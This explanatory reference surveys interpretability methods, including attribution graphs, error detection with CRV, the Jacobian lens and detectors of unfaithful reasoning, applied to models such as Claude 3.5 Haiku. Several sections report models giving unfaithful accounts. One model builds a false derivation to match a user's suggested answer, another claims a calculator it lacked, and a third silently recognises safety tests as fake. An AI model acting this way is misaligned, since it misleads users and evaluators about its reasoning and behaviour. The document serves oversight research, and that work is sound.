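Here f(x) is the score for image x, and each R is one pixel's share of that score. For the neural network, the largest shares fell on the horse and rider. For the older classifier, they fell on the lower left corner, which contained a small text credit for the image's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, and nobody had noticed that the tags were correlated with horses.

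The researchers confirmed this by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction of "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Researchers call reaching correct answers through wrong reasoning the Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes Hans as a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's face, and could not answer when he couldn't see it.

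Most horse pictures had no tag, so the classifier must also have used other cues. To find them, Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar heat maps automatically. The classifier labelled some pictures as horses because of a horse and rider, some because of a tag, and some because of wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. Using the same analysis, the researchers also found a fault in the neural network, which recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that made the pictures square. They had missed this when they looked through the heat maps by hand.

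### Reading activations and changing them

A heat map of a question's words is less useful for a language model, because most of the words matter and the evaluator wants to know what the model does with them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

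Researchers can train a probe to recognise the intermediate step, "Texas", in the activations. They can also split the activations into features, patterns like those found in the weather model GraphCast, and label each feature by the texts that activate it. Either way, finding "Texas" would only be correlational evidence, because the model might represent the state without using it to reach the answer.

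An attribution graph maps how features influence one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers train a transcoder, a substitute that imitates parts of the model using features. The strength of a link is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight of its connection to the second. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to the feature for saying "Austin" has a weight of 0.4, it adds 0.8 to that feature. The researchers trace the links back from the answer to the words of the question and drop the least important ones.

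The graph describes the substitute, so it provides only a hypothesis about how the real model works. Researchers test this hypothesis by changing activations in the real model, either patching in values from another run or suppressing a feature. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, found with a question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that it used the intermediate step. The graph also contained a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step route.

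| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | Train a classifier to read a property from activations | The information is present |
| Feature | Find a pattern and the texts that activate it | The pattern goes with a concept |
| Attribution graph | Trace influence between features in a substitute model | A causal hypothesis about the real model |
| Patching or suppression | Change activations in the real model and rerun it | The changed activations affect this answer |

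### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The addition example from the start of this reference shows why a false explanation doesn't always mean a bad method. In the attribution graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the sum. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path handles only the last digits, and its feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to one for "the sum ends in 5". Together, these results give 95, the only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5.

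Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the model answered 98, which fits the original size estimate but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 of 59 should have given 92, for 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. There is better evidence that the two paths are separate, since suppressing the last-digit features left the size estimate mostly intact, and suppressing the size features did not affect the last-digit path.

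The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. In one, the model had to supply the year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", and the model then predicted 1998. This suggests that the model had learned a reusable piece of arithmetic rather than just memorising one sum.

The graph only partly matches the school method that the model claimed to have used. The model does combine the 6 and the 9, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1, and the tens digit comes from the size estimate instead. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a different process.

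The explanation is therefore unfaithful, but the answer wasn't lucky. Combining an estimate with a last digit always gives the right sum if the estimate is off by less than 5. An evaluator would have to test the model on many sums to find out how often its estimates are that close.

### Working back from a suggested answer

In another problem, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate such a cosine without a tool. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model then gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product exactly 4. The true cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees.

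In the graph, the 4 from the user's message and the 5 from the upcoming multiplication led to a feature for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8". Suppressing these features moved the model's answer away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggestion, the model's written steps consistently ended at the new number. In a comparison problem, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. It used the square root of 64 and always reached the right answer, whatever the user suggested.

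The model gives a false account of how it reached both the cosine and the addition answers, but the cosine answer is correct only if the user's suggestion is. A user who suggested the correct answer would get it back with an apparent derivation. Richards and colleagues collected valid derivations of borrowed answers from small models, which may have produced them in a similar way, though nobody has traced how.

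Internal evidence can also support an answer. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, headache and pain under the ribs, and asked the model which one other symptom to check for. It chose visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia. Features for pre-eclampsia were active even though the word wasn't in the question. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested decreased appetite, a symptom of its other candidate diagnosis, bile-duct disorders. So the model had used the pre-eclampsia diagnosis to reach its original answer. This was a textbook case, and in other medical examples some of the contributing heuristics looked less clinically sound.

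### Predicting errors from attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues studied each graph by hand. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to detect bad steps automatically. Their method, called CRV, judges whether a step is correct, regardless of the final answer. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in four stages:

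1. They trained a transcoder for each layer and put it in place of the original component.
2. For every step the model wrote, they built an attribution graph.
3. They kept the parts of the graph that accounted for about 80% of the influence on the output, and summarised them in a list of numbers. These included how many features were active, how strongly, in which layers, how densely they were connected, and how confident the model was in its output.
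4. They trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

The steps came from logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and the school word problems in GSM8K. A program labelled the logical and arithmetic steps. A larger model labelled the GSM8K steps, and people reviewed a substantial part of its labels.

The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

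| | Logic | Arithmetic | School word problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRV (AUROC, %) | 75.9 | 92.5 | 70.2 |
| Best method using only the model's output scores | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| Best probe | 53.6 | 54.4 | 56.0 |
| Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of wrong ones (%) | 79.2 | 37.1 | 79.6 |

CRV clearly beats the simpler methods, but the last row shows that it is still far from practical use. Only 0.2% of the logic steps were wrong, so catching 95% of those errors would produce (0.792 × 0.998) / (0.95 × 0.002), or roughly 400, false alarms for each error caught.

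The structure of the graph contributes little to detecting errors, although the researchers describe the result as a structural fingerprint of error. AUROC on arithmetic falls only from 92.5% to 90.9% without the measurements of how features are connected, and falls more, to 88.3%, without the measurements of how active and influential individual features are.

The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57.0% on the word problems, below the best method that used only output scores. After training on logic, it scored 44.4%, worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks together scored 90.5% on arithmetic, nearly as high as the specialised one, and 70.6% on word problems, slightly higher than the specialised one. An evaluator would therefore need labelled mistakes from the kind of task being tested, which are hardest to get where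 experts disagree about what counts as a mistake.

The researchers also used the graphs to correct errors. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly got 14 for the inner sum, but then multiplied it by 7 before adding the other 7, and ended with 105. CRV flagged the second step, and the graph showed that a feature associated with multiplication was unusually active. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

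These corrections show that the features affected the output. They are weaker evidence that CRV had found the cause of the mistakes. With multiplication suppressed, addition was the only operation left in the expression, so the model might have written the right step whatever had gone wrong. A stronger test would use the same rule to choose features across many steps, then count how often changing those features repaired errors and how often it spoiled correct steps.

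### Putting activations into words

Several methods from 2026 translate activations into language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The pair scores higher the more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the descriptions were uninformative at first and improved during training. A high score doesn't guarantee that every sentence in a description is true, so a plausible but false description can mislead evaluators, as a chain of thought already can.

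The newest detailed results on a leading company's model come from a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer, at the current word and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

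J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activations at the chosen layer and h_final is those at the last layer. Multiplying an activation by J and passing the result through the model's normal output stage gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* gives the example of asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The open model Qwen answers correctly without writing anything first, so it has to work out "spider" internally.

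In Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug in code it was reading and had recognised suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens during safety tests, even when the model's output did not mention them. Suppressing those representations could lead the model to behave harmfully when it otherwise had not. Detecting such unwritten suspicion helps in hint experiments, where researchers can otherwise remove only the traces in which the model writes that it may be in a test.

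Suppressing everything the lens can read left the model fluent but impaired its more complex internal reasoning, so the model evidently uses these representations. But the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Outsiders can use it on open models but not on Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic has not released that model's weights.

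Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used the lens to build VERITAS, a detector of unfaithful reasoning. They compared faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question and found the words that best distinguished them at each layer and stage. VERITAS measures how strongly those words register as a model processes a new trace. Its balanced accuracy, averaged over five sets of questions, was 0.749 with activations from Qwen3 and 0.737 with Llama 3.1. Small models that read only the text scored 0.575 and 0.502 (calculated from the published results), where guessing gives 0.5. On biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, VERITAS scored only 0.641 and 0.621.

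The paper reports that the detector kept 88% to 90% of its accuracy when moved between four of the question sets without retraining. Guessing alone would keep about 69%, so the detector lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

A more basic limitation is that the activations usually don't come from the model that wrote the trace, because the researchers collected traces from various models and had Qwen3 or Llama 3.1 reread them. VERITAS is therefore more like a grader that uses its own activations than a tool for inspecting the model that wrote the trace. It can detect signs of unfaithfulness in the text, but not an influence that left no sign there.

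### Whether shared concepts cause the answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, asked whether a chain of thought involves the concepts that produce the model's direct answer. They had five small open models answer each question twice, once immediately and once after reasoning in writing. They then identified the features that were active at the answer in both runs, removed them from the immediate run, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

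Δp = P(answer) − P(answer after removing the shared features)

Removing the shared features lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of randomly chosen features that were active only in the immediate run hardly changed it. So a feature can be active and readable without the answer depending on it.

The overlap between the two runs only weakly predicted how much the shared features affected the answer. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median effect, against the 50% expected by chance. An evaluator who found similar concepts in both runs therefore could not conclude that those concepts drove the answer. Some of the shared features that did affect the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

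The researchers measured the features at the point where both runs were about to give the same answer, so some shared features may simply represent that answer. Removing a "say B" feature, for example, would make B less likely however the model had chosen it. The researchers also kept only questions where the two answers agreed, so the results don't cover harder questions that the model can answer only after writing out its reasoning.

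### How much these methods miss

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. Even these examples cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Some of the loss comes from the substitute model. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and still left a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller model, the substitute had an error of about 11.5% and predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest ones. The researchers add the missing amounts back as "error nodes", which make the output match but are themselves unexplained. In one example graph, about 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt through features, and the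 rest started at error nodes.

The graphs also leave out how the model selects which earlier words to use, a process called attention. This is a serious gap for benchmark questions. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking the correct option, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. For the same reason, the graph for the cosine problem doesn't explain why the model used the user's suggestion.

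The computing time and labour these methods require also limit their use. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a processor used in data centres. A trained person then needs one to two hours to understand a typical graph, and each graph explains the choice of one token. Reading the graphs for every token in a 500-token solution would take at least 500 hours, so an evaluator has to guess which tokens matter. CRV automates the reading, but its developers consider that it requires too many resources for routine checking.

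Causal tests have weaknesses too. Across 20 prompts, the influence predicted by the graphs correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing features. That is good agreement over short distances, but the substitute model diverges from the real one as a change passes through more layers. When testing a particular explanation, Ameisen and colleagues usually tried the change at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes confirmation more likely. Suppressing a feature can also fail to reveal its role if a parallel path produces the same answer, as the direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" might.

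Probes have the opposite weakness, because they can find information the model doesn't use. In the VAIR experiments, for example, a probe could often detect that a solution's steps were out of order when the model's verdict did not reflect this.

Even with a complete account of the computation, an evaluator would still have to decide whether the mechanism is a good one. A source tag is clearly the wrong way to recognise a horse, but it is less clear whether a riding hurdle is a fair clue, or whether estimating a sum's size is an acceptable way to add. Some researchers describe addition in models as a collection of rules of thumb, while others describe a "clock" method that represents numbers as positions on circles and adds by rotating them. Ameisen and colleagues think their features largely fit both descriptions. For a medical diagnosis or a legal argument, nobody has written down a reference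 mechanism to compare with the model's.

### Refuting an explanation with partial evidence

An evaluator doesn't need a full account of the model to show that an explanation is wrong. If a model presents a number as the result of a calculation, but the number changes when the user's suggestion changes, the explanation has left out something that decided the answer. Similarly, Lapuschkin and colleagues needed only the picture of the Ferrari to prove that the classifier could label an image as a horse because of a tag.

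The strength of such a refutation depends on what the explanation claims. The cosine case is the clearest, because the researchers found an influence that shouldn't have been there and showed that altering it changed the answer. For 36 + 59, they showed that the model used an estimate that its explanation omits, so the explanation is at least incomplete. They can't completely rule out that the model also carries the 1 in some part of the computation missing from the graph.

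Evidence that something is absent is weaker still. When the model had to find the same cosine without a suggestion from the user, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of real calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues accept that the model may have done some computation they couldn't see, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines. They also caution that if a safety audit using their present methods found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only modest evidence that it was safe, because there is a significant chance that the methods would have missed a problem.
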